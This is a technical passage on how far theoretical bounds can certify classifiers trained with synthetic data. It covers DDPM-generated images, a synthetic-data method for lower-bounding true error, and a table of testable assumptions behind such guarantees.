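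The link between discrepancy and gain is tentative, because each dataset has only four generators and the estimated discrepancy and measured gain are calculated partly from the same test errors. Better generators were also available. The CIFAR-10 DDPM had an FID of 11.0, while a carefully tuned one reaches about 3.2.

### Explaining trends without certifying a model

The bound correctly implies that a worse generator helps less and that a good classifier has little to gain, but the improvement it implies is far too small. With one DDPM image per real image, ViT's error on CIFAR-10 fell by 3.4 percentage points, whereas the sampling term in the bound falls by only 0.14 points when the constants are 1.

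The bound can overstate harm by even more. When Kua and Song trained the DDPM on only 20% of MNIST, the estimated discrepancy rose to 0.72. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, the bound therefore allows the excess risk to be 0.72 or more. Adding the synthetic images lowered accuracy by at most 0.54 percentage points for any of the four classifiers.

A higher upper bound doesn't mean a worse model. Even with better constants, the bound couldn't provide a guarantee, because that requires an upper limit on TV and samples give only a lower limit. Inserting the lower limit shows that the bound is at least a certain size, which can rule out a guarantee but not establish one.

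Held-out real data can give an upper limit on a model's excess risk without any assumption about the generator. Excess risk is at most the model's risk, because risk is never negative. If a classifier makes 5% errors on 10,000 real test images that played no part in training or selection, its excess risk is at most 0.062 with 95% confidence. With only 100 test images and the same error rate, the limit rises to 0.17.

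### Estimating true error from a few real labels

In November 2025, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, proposed using synthetic examples to make up for a small test set. Their method gives a lower limit on the true error of a model that has already been trained:

1. Divide the space of examples into regions, each centred on one of the real labelled test examples.
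2. Generate a large number of synthetic examples and record the model's loss on each.
3. Decide how many synthetic examples to keep in each region, based on how often the generator produces examples there, with an adjustment toward equal numbers.
4. In each region, keep the examples with the highest value of (synthetic loss) − |synthetic loss − real loss|, where the real loss is that of the region's test example.
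5. Repeat with new synthetic examples, keeping the best found so far.

Let F be the model's average loss on the chosen synthetic examples and ε the average difference between synthetic and real losses in the same region. With high probability,

true error ≥ (√(F − ε − B + C) − √C)².

B is a margin for having few real labels, and C is a smaller term that shrinks as the number of synthetic examples grows.

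The score in step 4 cannot exceed the loss on the real test example. F − ε is therefore at most the weighted error on the real test set, where each example's weight is its region's share of the synthetic data. All the information about whether the model is right comes from the real labels, because the generator supplies only the weights. With 500 equally weighted regions, B is 0.04 at about 80% confidence, the same margin that 500 real labels would give without a generator.

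The method can still help when the test set is unrepresentative, because the weights can correct its composition. Hoang Thanh and colleagues tested it on three tabular datasets (credit default, bank marketing and census income) with eight classifiers each. They drew 500 test examples, overrepresenting the rarer class. All 24 of the method's estimates were below the true error, by 0.001 to 0.045. A standard bootstrap limit, which resamples the test set, was too high in all 24 cases. Weighting the two classes by their known frequencies would have been a fairer comparison, since it also corrects the imbalance and needs no generator.

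Some of the limits' accuracy came from luck or tuning. For one classifier on the credit data, the limit was 0.220 and the true error was 0.224. The safety margin B is at least 0.04 here, so the weighted test error must have been at least 0.26. The test error was too high by an amount that happened to nearly cancel the margin. The theorem also requires the number of synthetic examples in each region to follow that region's real probability, but the method takes these probabilities from the generator. Some settings gave limits above the true error, and the recommended settings come from a search that compared results with the true error, which a user wouldn't know.

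In the main tests, the generator was trained on the same large dataset that defined the true error. The appendix reports a harder test on the bank data, with generators trained on only the 500 test examples. The model's raw error on their output was 0.35 to 0.48, compared with a true error of about 0.10, but the method's limits of 0.07 to 0.09 were still valid. This is encouraging, though the method has not been tried on images or text.

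The main drawback for certifying a model is that the method gives only a lower bound on the model's error rate, while a user usually needs an upper bound. Hoang Thanh and colleagues name the missing upper bound as an open problem.

### Recognizing a failed assumption

Simionescu and Costa damaged a synthetic dataset in several ways to see which measurements would change. The dataset started as fresh draws from the real distribution, so any change in the measurements came from the damage. Two of the measurements use a classifier tested on real data. "Quality" is the classifier's score when trained on synthetic data alone, relative to its score when trained on real data. "Utility" is the gain from adding synthetic data to a real training set, relative to the gain from adding the same number of new real examples.

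Replacing synthetic examples with copies of the training data reduced utility but made the synthetic data look more realistic, because the copies mixed well with the real examples. Flipping labels lowered both quality and utility, but it did not consistently change the results of a classifier that saw only the inputs. Replacing many examples in a class with copies of a single one lowered every score. Measuring realism alone would therefore miss the flipped labels and give the copied training data a better score.

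Utility can also distinguish between generators that have the same quality. On a toy problem with two interleaved spirals, SMOTE and a method that extrapolates beyond existing points both had perfect quality, but SMOTE's utility was 0.41 and the other method's was 0.73.

The table applies these and earlier results to the assumptions behind the guarantees. In most rows, data can refute the assumption but not confirm it.

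| Assumption | Can data test it? | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded loss | No data needed. The 0-1 loss is bounded; squared loss and cross-entropy are not, unless someone caps them | A few examples dominate the average loss, which changes sharply from sample to sample |
| Lipschitz loss | Partly. Two close examples with very different losses refute a proposed L; for some models L follows from the weights | Tiny changes to an input flip the prediction, and the risk gap exceeds L·W₁ |
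| Shared label rule | Yes, where real and synthetic inputs overlap, by having experts relabel a random set of synthetic examples. Unlabelled data can't test it | The model makes confident errors on kinds of real input that are common in the synthetic data |
| Coverage | Only in part. Real examples with no synthetic ones nearby suggest a gap, but no finite sample proves that there is none | Errors cluster in particular real cases, and more synthetic data doesn't reduce them |
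| Independence of generator and real sample | Usually a matter of record: check what the generator was trained on. Synthetic examples that lie closer to the training data than to held-out real data suggest copying | Realism scores are high, but adding synthetic data brings little or no gain |
| Uniform stability | Only in part. Replacing one example and retraining with the same random seed gives a lower limit on β | Predictions change noticeably after a single replacement |
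| Correct specification (the model class contains the true relation) | Partly. A much lower validation error from a richer class refutes it | Synthetic data with correct labels but the wrong mix of inputs still make the model worse |
| Generator that converges to P | Partly. Refit it on real samples of several sizes and track the estimated discrepancy; a fall is encouraging but doesn't prove that TV is falling | The discrepancy levels off, as for the CIFAR-10 VAE, which stayed between 0.77 and 0.79 with five times as much real data |
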